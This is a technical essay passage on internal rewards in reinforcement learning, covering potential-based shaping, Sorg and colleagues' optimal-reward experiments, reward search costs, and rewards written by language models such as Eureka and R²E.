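A designer who fears that a capable agent will exploit a proxy could instead reward fitness directly and work on building a better agent. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis gives this position some support. It holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals by computation, the hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

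They also prove that a reward can express a designer's goal exactly when the designer's preferences meet five consistency conditions. Preferences with a hard limit can break these conditions, such as wanting a robot to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average battery use below some level. But even a reward that expresses the goal perfectly may be hard to learn from. In the worm world, one point per worm was exactly what the designer wanted, but the agent given that reward starved.

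### Added rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping is a way to help the agent without changing its goal. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward to each move from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, could make a worse behaviour look best in some world.

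Suppose the potential is 0 at the vole's burrow, 1 on the path, 2 at the hedge and 3 at the bramble, and γ is 0.9. The three steps to the bramble then earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their discounted total is

[γΦ(path) − Φ(burrow)] + γ[γΦ(hedge) − Φ(path)] + γ²[γΦ(bramble) − Φ(hedge)] = γ³Φ(bramble) − Φ(burrow)

The potentials of the path and the hedge are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. Only the potentials of the bramble and the burrow remain, which gives 0.729 × 3 − 0 = 2.187. Any other three-step route from the burrow to the bramble would earn the same total.

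The vole can't keep this gain either. If it stays at the bramble, it receives 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 on every later step, which adds up to −2.187 when discounted back to the burrow. If it wanders off instead, all the terms between the first and last still cancel, and discounting shrinks the last one towards zero. Over a long life, shaping adds −Φ(burrow) to the vole's total whatever the vole does, so shaping can't favour one way of living over another.

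Rewards without this form can encourage unintended behavior. Sorg describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for heading the right way. The agent rode in circles until they added a penalty for heading the wrong way. Potential-based shaping prevents this because an agent gains no net shaping reward by returning to where it started.

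Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learners that have the same experiences to show why shaping amounts to changing the starting estimates. One learner receives the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at zero, while the other receives no shaping reward and starts with each estimate equal to the state's potential. When they first step from the path to the hedge, the shaped learner's prediction error is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.8, and the other's is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The errors remain equal from then on, so the two sets of estimates always differ by the state's potential. That potential is the same for every action available in the state, so the learners make the same choices.

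A designer could therefore skip the shaping and start the agent with better estimates. But bad estimates can do harm. Wiewiora notes that when estimates start too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal may grow exponentially with the size of the world.

### What shaping can and can't repair

Singh and colleagues object that the effect of shaping fades with experience, and that preserving the best behaviour is of limited use to an agent that will never reach it. Fitness over the agent's whole life is what matters, and it usually depends more on how fast the agent learns than on how well it would eventually behave.

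Shaping can greatly change what a limited agent does, even though it leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so the argument about unreachable behaviour is too sweeping. For example, a vole on the path, able to plan only one step ahead, sees no berry within reach and has no reason to prefer the hedge to the burrow. Setting the potentials to the true values (0.729 at the burrow, 0.81 on the path and 0.9 at the hedge) gives it a reason. Moving to the hedge then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while turning back gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.15, so the vole goes on to the hedge.

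Sorg shows that a potential based on the true value of every state completely corrects a planner whose only fault is looking too few steps ahead, so no other internal reward can do better for that agent. But a designer who knows those values has already solved the task.

Shaping can't correct a faulty model like the one in the hidden-worm experiment. An agent that plans without a depth limit adds up the shaping rewards along each imagined route, and they cancel as they do in the vole's sum.

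### Six kinds of agent

Sorg and colleagues define six agents to separate the benefit of a better reward from that of a better agent. The columns of this table show how much freedom the designer has to choose everything about the agent except its reward.

| | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings within practical limits | Best agent with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | A | B | C |
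| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

Suppose the only setting is planning depth, the designer usually picks two steps, and the computer can handle at most four. Agent A plans two steps ahead using the fitness-based reward. B uses the same reward with whichever depth up to four works best. C can be any agent at all. D plans two steps ahead using the internal reward that suits that depth. E's designer chooses the depth and the reward together. F has the best reward and no limits.

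If ≤ means "achieves no more fitness than", then

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E

Each comparison holds because the designer of the later agent could have chosen the earlier one. The ordering doesn't show whether D beats B, which a designer with a limited budget would want to know. Moving right along the top row improves the agent and moving down improves the reward, and which move gains more depends on the task.

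Sorg and colleagues make two conjectures. They expect E to beat B in many environments, so that a good internal reward closes part of the gap between B and C. They also expect that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a separate reward, so C does as well as F. (The 2010 paper prints "E and F" here, but its reasoning fits C and F, and Sorg's dissertation compares the right pair.)

The conjecture about unlimited agents is true almost by definition. The designer of C may choose any rule that links histories to actions, including the one that earns the most fitness, and F can't improve on that. Internal rewards probably do matter less as agents approach this limit, but it doesn't follow that every improvement in an agent reduces the gain from them.

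Finding B and E exactly would take far too much computation, so the experiments compare agents like A and D. These comparisons show how a better reward can help an agent with given settings. The gain might be smaller for a designer who tuned those settings thoroughly.

### Looking further ahead

The clearest test varies how far an agent can plan. Sorg and colleagues used the worm world with its three dead-end corridors, but now the agent could see where the worm was. It never had to look more than eight steps ahead to reach and eat the worm. For every planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best weights on eating and the recency bonus. They then measured fitness over 200,000 steps, averaged across 200 trials.

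At planning depth 0, the agent moved at random whatever its reward. From depth 8 onwards, the fitness-based reward already produced the best possible behaviour. Between these depths, the internal reward helped a great deal, and in some cases the agent did as well as or better than one with the fitness-based reward that planned two steps further. That substantially reduces the planning needed, because with five actions, an agent that checks every sequence has 25 times as many to consider when it looks two steps further.

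This comparison is fairer to the fitness-based reward than the hidden-worm experiment was, because an agent with that reward still explores when it can see no meal within its planning depth. It rates all its actions equally and picks one at random until it comes within range of a meal. The recency bonus still did better, because it sent the agent systematically around the grid. This is evidence that the proxy's advantage comes partly from how the agent explores.

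The gain was greatest at intermediate depths. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a very weak agent could at first gain more from an internal reward as it becomes more capable, because it needs some ability before it can use one.

### Unlimited planning with a poor memory

The agent in the hidden-worm experiment had no limit on how far it could plan. These were the average results per step:

| Agent | Worms per step |
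|---|---|
| Planner with fitness-based reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Planner with best internal reward | 0.0745 |
| Planner that tracks its beliefs about the worm | 0.1153 |

The planner in the first row is essentially the one that gained nothing from an internal reward when it could see the worm. With the worm hidden, the planner did far worse than an agent that didn't plan at all. "More capable" is therefore too vague to predict whether an agent will benefit from an internal reward. An agent may plan as well as the task requires and still depend on a proxy because it lacks something else.

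More planning can even hurt performance. Sorg's dissertation includes a version of the experiment with hidden worms, in which agents planned to different depths using a mistaken model. Those that kept the fitness-based reward did worse when they planned further ahead than when they looked only one step ahead, because deeper planning made them rely more on the mistaken model.

The last row is the best evidence for improving the agent instead of adding an internal reward, since the agent that kept track of where the worm could be did best and needed no proxy. Removing the agent's limit seems the better choice when a designer can do it. An internal reward also gave large gains in the same group's experiments with a dark room and a strong wind, where the agent's model was wrong in only one place.

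### A swinging arm

Sorg and colleagues designed the foraging worlds themselves, so they also tried a standard problem called acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint. The agent can apply force only at the elbow and has to swing the tip above a line. It does this 50 times, and its fitness falls by one for every step it takes.

The agent used Q-learning with a simplified picture of the arm, which divided each angle and speed into a number of bins. With few bins, the agent generalises quickly but confuses different positions. With many, it sees more detail but has more to learn. The researchers varied the number of bins and, at each setting, searched for the best combination of a constant and a reward for the tip's height, h, which runs from −1 to 1. The best reward they found was about the same throughout:

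reward = −0.1 + h

The internal reward helped at every setting except the coarsest, where the agent's estimates were too crude to use height. From many starting points, changing the reward helped more than changing the number of bins, so here D often beat the fitness-based agents that the designer could reach by adjusting that number.

The same reward shows how greater skill could make a proxy worse. The line is at a height of 0.5, so an agent that held the tip at 0.4 would earn 0.3 per step without ever finishing. The agents evidently didn't learn to do this, probably because a swinging arm is hard to hold still. A more skilful agent might learn to, and the plain penalty for each step would be safer for that agent.

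### Why limits persist

In these small worlds, a better agent removes the need for a proxy, but the agents were effectively unlimited only because the tasks were very easy. Planning eight steps ahead is enough in a world of nine squares, but no agent can plan through all of the about 10²⁸ positions in the board game Othello.

More time to learn doesn't necessarily remove the gain either. In the fishing world, the best internal reward kept an advantage of about 450 points in lives lasting from 40,000 steps to 50,000, the longest Sorg tested. Agents with either kind of reward learned to fish in that time, but the internal reward led the agent to fish sooner, and the slower learner never caught up. The advantage becomes a smaller share of the total as life gets longer, but that matters little to a designer whose agents have short lives.

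Curiosity is a proxy that an ideal agent could do without. Sorg describes an agent that assigns a probability to every world it might be in and counts what it will learn among the consequences of each action. It would look down an unknown corridor because there might be food there, even without a reward for novelty. This calculation is intractable in general, so Sorg's agent instead plans as if the average of all the possible worlds were the real one. Planning this way ignores the value of learning, so the agent also receives a bonus for actions whose results it is unsure of. With a suitable weight, the bonus provably leads to efficient exploration.

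Shaping also has limits in large problems. Practical planners can't consider every possible future, so they sample some. Sorg tested such planners in mazes of 25 squares with eight pits, where each move had a 20% chance of going sideways. If a step past a pit has a 10% chance of ending in it, a planner that samples two outcomes will miss the danger 81% of the time. A general internal reward can penalise that step, but a potential adds the same total reward to any two equally long routes with the same start and end, even if only one runs past the pit.

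General rewards beat potentials in these mazes and brought the agents close to the best behaviour at every planning depth tested. With potentials set to the true values, agents that planned one step ahead did better than agents that planned three, because every extra step added more sampling errors. But the maze comparison was biased towards general rewards, because they had a separate number for each combination of square, move and result, enough to encode the solution to a maze almost move by move. General rewards also did better in Othello, which is a fairer test because Sorg built both kinds of reward from the same 64 features, one for each square of the board.

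### Curiosity bonuses that keep the best behaviour

Later agents with deep neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. The random-network bonus helped agents explore Montezuma's Revenge but also distracted them with skulls and laser gates. Several researchers have tried to keep the exploration without the distraction by turning curiosity bonuses into a form of shaping.

The method in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives the agent its bonuses during an episode, such as one game, and subtracts them all at the last step. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises this method, so a designer can, for example, subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. An alternative called policy-invariant explicit shaping steadily shrinks the bonuses to zero before training ends. In theory, all of these methods preserve the best behaviour. The ones that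 subtract bonuses also sped up learning in small worlds.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested the three approaches in Montezuma's Revenge, and none did better than the plain random-network bonus. Discounting may be one reason subtraction fails in long games. If γ is 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of about 23,000. A penalty that large could easily outweigh the points in the game. Shrinking the bonuses avoids such penalties but leaves the agent without help later in training.

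Forbes and colleagues therefore designed a method that changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter the agent's choice. Suppose jumping a gap will earn the agent 5 points in the long run, while playing with a skull will earn 4 points plus 3 in curiosity bonuses. The agent would choose the skull for its total of 7, so the method cuts the bonus to just under 1, which keeps the skull's total just below 5. If the bonus were only half a point, the agent would still jump the gap, so the method would leave the bonus unchanged.

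The agents did better with this method than with the plain bonus. Potential-based methods can't reproduce it, because they require the total bonus to be the same whichever action the agent takes. But the ideal version of the method relies on the true long-term value of each action, and a real agent has only its own estimates, which are likely to be poor early in training, when exploration matters most.

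The failure of the older methods supports Singh and colleagues' objection in a much larger agent, since a guarantee about the best behaviour did little to help agents that were still far from it. The success of the new method suggests that the plain bonus had also been lowering the agents' scores. But these results come from one game that is well known for needing exploration, and Taïga and colleagues found that curiosity bonuses gave no overall benefit across 60 Atari games.

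### Agents that start with knowledge

The agents in all these experiments began with little or no knowledge of their tasks. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before reinforcement learning starts, which should reduce its need for added reward on any particular problem. Suppose a developer rewards only correct solutions and lets the model try each problem 16 times. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, there is about an 81% chance that at least one attempt will succeed and be reinforced. If it solves a problem one time in 10,000, the chance is about 0.16%. A reward for partial progress, or for trying something new, could then determine whether the model learns to solve the problem.

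A stronger starting model solves more problems often enough for the direct reward to work. Developers can then move on to problems the model almost never solves, where an added reward could help again. To find out whether stronger models need the added reward less, a researcher could train models of several strengths on the same problems, with and without it, and compare the gains. Neither Sorg's experiments nor those of Forbes and colleagues make this comparison. If the planning-depth results are a guide, the gain could grow before it shrinks as models get stronger, because a model too weak to make partial progress would never earn a reward for it.

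## Whether a good internal reward can be found at an acceptable cost

A limited agent may gain from a separate internal reward, but someone has to find one that works. The surest way to test a candidate is to run agents with it for their whole lifetimes. The boxes experiment took at least 108 billion simulated steps to choose a reward this way for an agent that lives for 10,000 steps. A designer with that much computing power could have used it for a better agent instead, such as one that plans further ahead.

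### Weak and strong mitigation

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, distinguish between a good reward existing and the search for it being worthwhile. An internal reward weakly mitigates an agent's limits if the agent achieves higher fitness with it than with the fitness-based reward, however the designer found it:

F(A, best internal reward) > F(A, fitness-based reward)

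Here F is expected fitness and A is the agent, which is the same on both sides.

Strong mitigation also counts the cost of the search. Suppose the designer can afford τ milliseconds of computing time per decision and may choose the agent's settings, such as its planning depth. Strong mitigation holds if

max F(agents that also search for a reward, cost ≤ τ) > max F(agents with the fitness-based reward, cost ≤ τ)

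For example, an agent with a fixed amount of computation might plan six steps ahead with the fitness-based reward, or plan four steps ahead and use the remaining computation to improve the reward. If it eats more worms with the second option, improving the reward was the better use of that computation. The hidden-worm experiment showed only weak mitigation, because its results did not count the computation needed to find the bonus. Weak mitigation can still be valuable in practice, since a designer who uses the same reward for a long time can spread the computation needed to find it over that whole period.

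### An agent that looks for its own reward

Bratman and colleagues built agents with two parts, a critic that chooses the reward and an actor that tries to collect it. At each step:

1. The critic observes the world, the actor's internal state and the latest fitness-based reward.
2. It chooses a reward function for the actor.
3. The actor plans with that reward function and takes an action.
4. The critic uses the fitness-based reward that follows to judge its choice.

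The critic is a reinforcement learner whose actions are reward functions. In the simplest version, each candidate is like a slot machine with an unknown payout, and the critic must divide its time between trying new candidates and using the best one so far. It keeps each candidate for a while before judging it, because a quick judgment could credit the wrong one. If one reward function sends the vole to a distant bramble and the critic replaces it just before the vole eats, the replacement gets the credit.

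In the first test, the actor looked for food in a small grid with three corridors, planning 3 to 11 steps ahead. One critic chose among 125 rewards that combined bonuses for neglected places, rare actions and distance to the food. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a shallow planner combined with a search for a reward did better than a deeper planner with the fitness-based reward. With more time, the deeper planner did better, and at 11 steps it behaved optimally.

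Three other worlds had similar thresholds when the designer gave the actor a model:

| World | Main difficulty for the actor | Searching for a reward paid off below |
|---|---|---|
| Small foraging grid | short planning depth | 0.22 ms per decision |
| Larger grid with pits | few simulated futures | 8 ms |
| Grid with dark rooms | few simulated futures and a mistaken model | 2 ms |
| Taxi collecting a passenger | few simulated futures | 4 ms |

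When actors had to learn their own models in the two larger foraging worlds, the search was worthwhile at every budget tested. Bratman and colleagues think this is partly because the chosen rewards led the actors to explore in ways that gathered better information. In the taxi world, a critic could succeed by choosing a different reward for each situation, in effect setting subgoals such as reaching a certain square. A critic that had to choose one reward for all situations did badly, and even the critic that could vary the reward failed when the actor was still learning its model.

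### Othello

Bratman and colleagues then tried the board game Othello. The actor chose moves by simulating between 50 and 500 possible continuations, each 5 to 25 moves deep. Its internal reward gave each of the 64 squares a weight, which was positive or negative depending on whose piece was there. The critic adjusted these weights over 30,000 games against a fixed opponent.

Learning the weights slowed the agent down. At the largest settings, it took nearly twice as long per move as an agent that did the same amount of planning without learning a reward. But it needed fewer and shorter simulations to play well, so it won more often when both agents had the same time per move. This held on both the standard board and a smaller 6 × 6 one.

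The result is the paper's best evidence that reward search can be worth the computing time it takes in a large problem, but the comparison is narrow. The agent without reward search could use extra time only to plan more. It learned nothing from one game to the next, while the agent with reward search had 30,000 games to adapt to a particular opponent. The experiment shows that learning a reward was better than planning more, but not that a reward was the best thing to learn. A designer could also have used those games to learn a value function for judging positions.

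Bingyao Liu, Singh and colleagues extended the idea to teams in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (2014). The whole team shares one fitness function, but each agent learns its own internal reward. For instance, two voles that are both rewarded for the team's berries might keep going to the same bramble, while different rewards could send them to different ones. In two simple worlds, teams with individual rewards specialised more and outperformed teams with a single shared reward, even after the researchers accounted for the resources used to learn the rewards. But learning is harder in a team, because each agent's best reward depends on rewards that its teammates are still changing.

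### Evolving rewards as programs

The amount of computation a search needs also depends on how it chooses the next candidate. The early experiments tried every combination of a few preset values, which quickly becomes impossible as the reward takes more information into account. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming, as Sequeira and colleagues later did for their appraisal signals. Each of Niekum's candidate rewards is a short program in a language that can express any computable function.

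In the hunger and thirst world, the evolved reward beat the best one from the earlier exhaustive search, although both depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The evolved rewards could take any numerical value, while the exhaustive search was limited to a coarse set. When the programs could also use the agent's position, evolution was slower for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward. Adding two or four random numbers as inputs slowed evolution only a little.

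This suggests that a designer needn't know in advance which facts matter. But Niekum tested the method in one small world, and evaluating each candidate reward still required running agents for full lifetimes.

### Improving the reward during one life

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, published the same year by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, avoids starting a new life for each candidate. The agent plans with its current reward, observes how much fitness-based reward it earns, and adjusts the internal reward slightly. To decide on the direction, it splits the effect of a reward weight w into two parts:

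∂F/∂w = ∂F/∂π × ∂π/∂w

Here π is the policy. The first factor is how much fitness changes with the agent's choices, and the second is how much those choices change with the weight.

Suppose a vole looks one step ahead and gets a bonus of w × (1 − 1/c) for going to a place it last visited c steps ago. It can go to the hedge, where c is 10, or the burrow, where c is 2, so the bonuses are 0.9w and 0.5w. The vole chooses at random but favours the option with the higher bonus, and goes to the hedge with probability

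1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.4w))

When w is 0, the vole goes to the hedge with probability 0.5. Raising w to 0.1 increases that probability to 0.55. If going to the hedge yields 0.4 more berries on average, this change adds an average of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 berries, so the vole should raise w.

The vole doesn't know in advance that the hedge is worth 0.4 more berries, so it keeps a fading record of how its recent choices depended on w. When it eats, it moves w in the direction that would have made those choices more likely. If it plans several steps ahead, it traces the effect of w back through every imagined step, a calculation much like planning.

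Under certain conditions, the method provably settles on a stable reward, usually one that no small change would improve, though a very different reward might still be better. In a worm world where the agents could see the worm, those that planned fewer than six steps ahead benefited from adjusting their rewards during a life of 5,000 steps. Those that planned six steps ahead didn't benefit, because the worm was never more than six steps away.

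A reward stored as a table, with a separate number for every action in every situation, eventually led to the best behaviour at every planning depth. A reward calculated with a short formula, based on how recently the agent had done things, led to the best behaviour sooner when the agent planned three to five steps ahead, but never did so at the shallowest depths.

The table could even compensate for a false model that left out the walls between the corridors, though learning then took more than ten times as long. Agents that planned further ahead were the slowest to recover, and the agent that didn't plan at all learned fastest. An agent that doesn't plan prefers the action with the highest immediate reward, so learning its reward is the same as learning its policy, and there is no separate search for a reward.

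These results somewhat overstate the total savings in computation, because the researchers chose the best learning settings separately for each planning depth and didn't count the runs needed to find them.

### When the agent is learning too

That method improves the reward of a planner with a fixed way of turning rewards into actions. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adapted the idea to neural networks that learn their behaviour. One network, with parameters θ, chooses actions. Another, with parameters η, produces a bonus i, which the agent adds to the fitness-based reward e with a weight λ. The two networks learn in turn:

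θ′ = θ + α ∂J_total/∂θ

η′ = η + β (∂J_fit/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂η)

J_total is the expected sum of e + λi, J_fit is the expected sum of e alone, and α and β set the size of each update. The first equation changes the agent's behaviour to earn more of both rewards. The second changes the bonus by estimating how a different bonus would have altered that update, and whether the resulting behaviour would have earned more fitness-based reward. It therefore doesn't favour a bonus just because the agent can collect it easily. To reduce the experience the agent needs, the method uses the same episode for both updates and corrects for the small change in behaviour between them.

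Zheng and colleagues tested a learned bonus on 15 Atari games, with 50 million steps per run. Agents with the learned bonus beat agents trained on the score alone in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. In every game except Space Invaders and Asterix, they also beat agents given a constant bonus for staying alive.

In a second set of experiments, simulated robots received their fitness-based reward only once every 20 steps. The learned bonus improved performance in four of five tasks and worsened it in the fifth, which used a four-legged robot. In three tasks, agents did about as well when they learned from the bonus alone, so it must have contained much of the information in the delayed reward.

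It is less clear whether the method's benefits justify the extra training. The method trains two additional networks. For the Atari agents with the learned bonus, the researchers also tried six values of λ and four of another setting and reported the best results, while the agents trained on the score alone kept their standard settings. If they tried every combination, each reported result took 24 times as much experience as appears in the comparison. The robot experiments are fairer because the researchers didn't tune the method separately for each task.

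The second equation also accounts for only the next update. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) instead consider the behaviour the agent would eventually settle on. They use bi-level optimisation, in which an inner process trains the agent on a given reward and an outer process changes the reward to raise the trained agent's fitness.

Following every step of the inner training would take a lot of memory. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that updates stop once training has settled. If Δ(θ, φ) is the average update to the agent's parameters θ under reward parameters φ, then Δ is 0 at that point, and it has to stay 0 if φ changes slightly and the agent settles again. This gives

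dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ × ∂Δ/∂φ

For example, if Δ = 3φ − 2θ, training stops at θ = 1.5φ, and the formula gives −(−2)⁻¹ × 3 = 1.5 without going back through the training steps. In large networks, the method approximates the inverse, and the computation and memory it uses grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

The designer supplies a fitness-based reward and a hint, an additional reward that may or may not help. The method learns how much weight to give each in every state. It also favours rewards that work when the agent looks only a short way ahead, which encourages immediate feedback. The table shows average scores in two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a hill.

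| How the agent uses the hint | Pole, good hint | Pole, bad hint | Car, good hint | Car, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns how much weight to give it | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adds it to the reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Uses it for shaping | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Learning the weights lowers the score by about 2% when the pole hint is good and prevents a collapse when it is bad. The poor results for shaping don't contradict the proof that potential-based shaping is safe, because these hints depended on the agent's action as well as its state. With a hint worth 1 for each correct action and a discount factor of 0.99, two correct actions in a row give a shaping reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which slightly penalizes the agent for behaving well.

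A designer can also search for a better learning rule instead of a better reward. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had a computer learn, from the experience of many agents in many environments, how agents should update their predictions and behaviour. The resulting rule outperformed existing ones on Atari games. If better rules correct some of the weaknesses that internal rewards compensate for, searching for rules is another strong alternative use of the budget for a reward search.

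### Rewards written by language models

Gradient methods need someone to design a reward formula with adjustable numbers. Since 2023, researchers have often had language models write the reward as code. In Eureka, the best-known early system, a language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of rewards. The system trains an agent with each reward, and the model uses the training results to revise the best reward.

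Chang, Liu and colleagues point out in *R2E* (October 2026) that Eureka keeps only the latest round's winner, so it can lose a better reward from an earlier round. Their system keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. As Explorer it writes a reward unlike the current best ones, as Guardian it makes cautious improvements to the best one, and as Evolver it combines two of the current best. The first round assigns no roles, the second has mostly Explorers, and the last has no Explorers.

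Each search tests 80 rewards, 16 in each of five rounds. Chang and colleagues ran all the automatic methods with the same language model, Qwen3-Max. These are average scores from four simulated robot tasks:

| Task | Reward only for success | Written by experts | Eureka | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot running | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.59 | 7.26 |
| Robot hand turning an object (Allegro) | 0.06 | 11.37 | 19.24 | 23.45 |
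| Robot hand turning an object (Shadow) | 0.05 | 6.94 | 4.93 | 8.96 |
| Robot arm opening a drawer | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

R²E scored an average of 2.49 across six tasks, on a scale where the success-only reward scores 0 and the experts' reward scores 1. More than half of that average comes from the drawer-opening task, because the experts' reward barely worked there. On the other five tasks, R²E averaged about 1.36, still a clear improvement over the experts' reward.

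A complete search took between 46 minutes and about 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The language model cost less than one yuan (about 14 US cents) per task, so almost all the expense came from training agents. Smaller searches did worse, with the running robot scoring 4.83 after one round of 16 rewards and 5.76 after three rounds, both below the experts' 6.33.

These results show that language models can find good rewards for a modest sum, but they don't demonstrate strong mitigation, because the agents with simple success rewards didn't get 80 times as much training, or a better learning method, to match the resources used in the search. More training might not have helped with the drawer, where these agents scored almost nothing, but it could have narrowed the gap on other tasks.

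The low price also doesn't account for what the language model already knows. R²E scored 9.63 on the Shadow hand with GPT-5.4, but only 0.56 with a weaker model. The experts' rewards for these tasks are public, so the models may well have learned from them or from similar code. A designer with an unfamiliar task might need a longer search.

### A search with no fitness function

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (*Habitats*, November 2026) let language models invent rewards without telling them what the designer wants. Each reward has its own agent, and the system scores every agent on every reward. The system keeps a reward if its own agent does better on it than any other agent in the population and better than random behaviour. One language model then looks for gaps in the population and proposes new kinds of reward, and another writes the code.

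A simulated cheetah learned to gallop backwards from one reward. In a world with a deck of cards, rewards for simple sorting developed into games that combined number patterns. The average behavioural diversity of the final populations was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 when the system mutated rewards without the planning model.

To test whether these behaviours were useful, Bolouri and colleagues gave a new agent 15 of the trained card players and ten tasks chosen beforehand. The agent learned which player to use at each moment. After 10,000 practice games per task, its win rate was 62% against agents that had learned each task from scratch over 20,000 games. Ties counted as half a win, and on five of the ten tasks both approaches averaged exactly 10 points, so the advantage came from only a few tasks.

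The comparison leaves out the games used to evolve the players. Each player trained for 20,000 games, so the 15 in the library took 300,000, not counting the discarded ones. If the library saves 10,000 games on each new task, it would take at least 30 tasks to save as many games as were used to build it. That could be worthwhile for a designer who expects many unknown tasks, but not for one with a single goal.

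### When fitness is expensive or wrong

All the other methods assume that the designer can measure fitness quickly, often and correctly. Measuring it is much easier in simulation. R²E trained the running robot in 4,096 copies of its simulated world at once, and the Allegro hand in 16,384. A physical robot that makes 20 decisions a second would take about 14 hours to complete the million steps that Zheng and colleagues gave each simulated robot. Testing 80 rewards this way would take 46 days of continuous running, even if nothing broke.

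Gradient methods can improve an internal reward within one life because some fitness-based reward arrives during that life. If the designer can score only the finished life, as when fitness is the number of surviving offspring, these methods have little to guide their adjustments. The designer then has to go back to comparing whole lives.

If the measurement is wrong, the designer also loses the guarantee that the best internal reward is at least as good as the fitness-based one, because the guarantee applies only to the score used in the search. For the running robot, that score is forward speed, so a search would select a slightly faster gait even if that gait would soon damage a real robot's joints. Testing more rewards makes it more likely that one will score well by exploiting such an omission, as the simulated humanoids did by hopping backwards. Gupta and colleagues' method would not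 help either, because it assumes the fitness-based reward is correct and would learn to ignore a good hint that conflicted with it.

People can sometimes judge qualities that a formula misses. Chang and colleagues also tested REvolve, a system that originally relied on human feedback, but they replaced the feedback with automatic scores so that the search could run by itself. If a search trained 80 agents and a person spent five minutes judging each one, the judging would take almost seven hours. That is reasonable for an important task, but people can also overlook faults, and nobody could score each of the millions of steps that a gradient method learns from.

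## Whether an internal reward chosen in one environment works in another

An internal reward found by search isn't guaranteed to work in environments the search didn't sample, even if the search measured fitness perfectly. For example, a vole whose reward suits hedges and brambles may starve in a marsh.

After the designer chooses a reward, the environment, the agent or the definition of fitness can change. A reward may still work after one of these changes but fail after another. The environment changes if the brambles die and the only berries left are across a stream. The agent changes if the vole is given a better memory or a longer life, and it may then need a different reward in the same field. The definition of fitness changes if the designer starts counting seeds instead of berries.

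The best internal reward can depend heavily on the agent. In Sorg's fishing world, giving the agent a slightly longer life reversed the best reward. For the swinging arm, however, the best reward hardly depended on the agent's settings.

### A dark room and a strong wind

Sorg and colleagues chose rewards in two small grid worlds, then tested the rewards from each world in the other. In both worlds, the agent can see the worm and plans without a depth limit, but one move in ten does not go as intended.

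In the Dark Room world, worms appear alternately in the two right-hand corners. The short route between these corners passes through a dark room of two squares that the agent can't tell apart. With the fitness-based reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the side it had entered from, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side.

In the Windy world, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and moves from the fan's square fail 95% of the time. In the agent's model, the result of a move doesn't depend on where the worm is, so the model can't represent a wind that changes direction with the worm's location. With the fitness-based reward, the agent tries to push past the fan, although walking around it is quicker.

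The candidate rewards had three terms:

reward = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × model error + β₃ × novelty

Novelty is high for actions the agent has rarely tried, which gives the agent a reason to start building a model. Unlike the prediction error that curiosity researchers use, the model-error term squares a running average of the agent's errors. Suppose the agent expects heads with probability 0.5. Its error for heads is 0.5 when the coin lands heads and −0.5 when it lands tails. For a fair coin these errors average out and the term stays near zero, as it would for a television showing random images. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the errors average 0.4 and the term is about 0.16.

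The table gives the weights and the average number of worms per step over 200,000 steps.

| Reward | Just eaten | Model error | Novelty | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found in Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found in Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
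| Rounded | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the difficult squares | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

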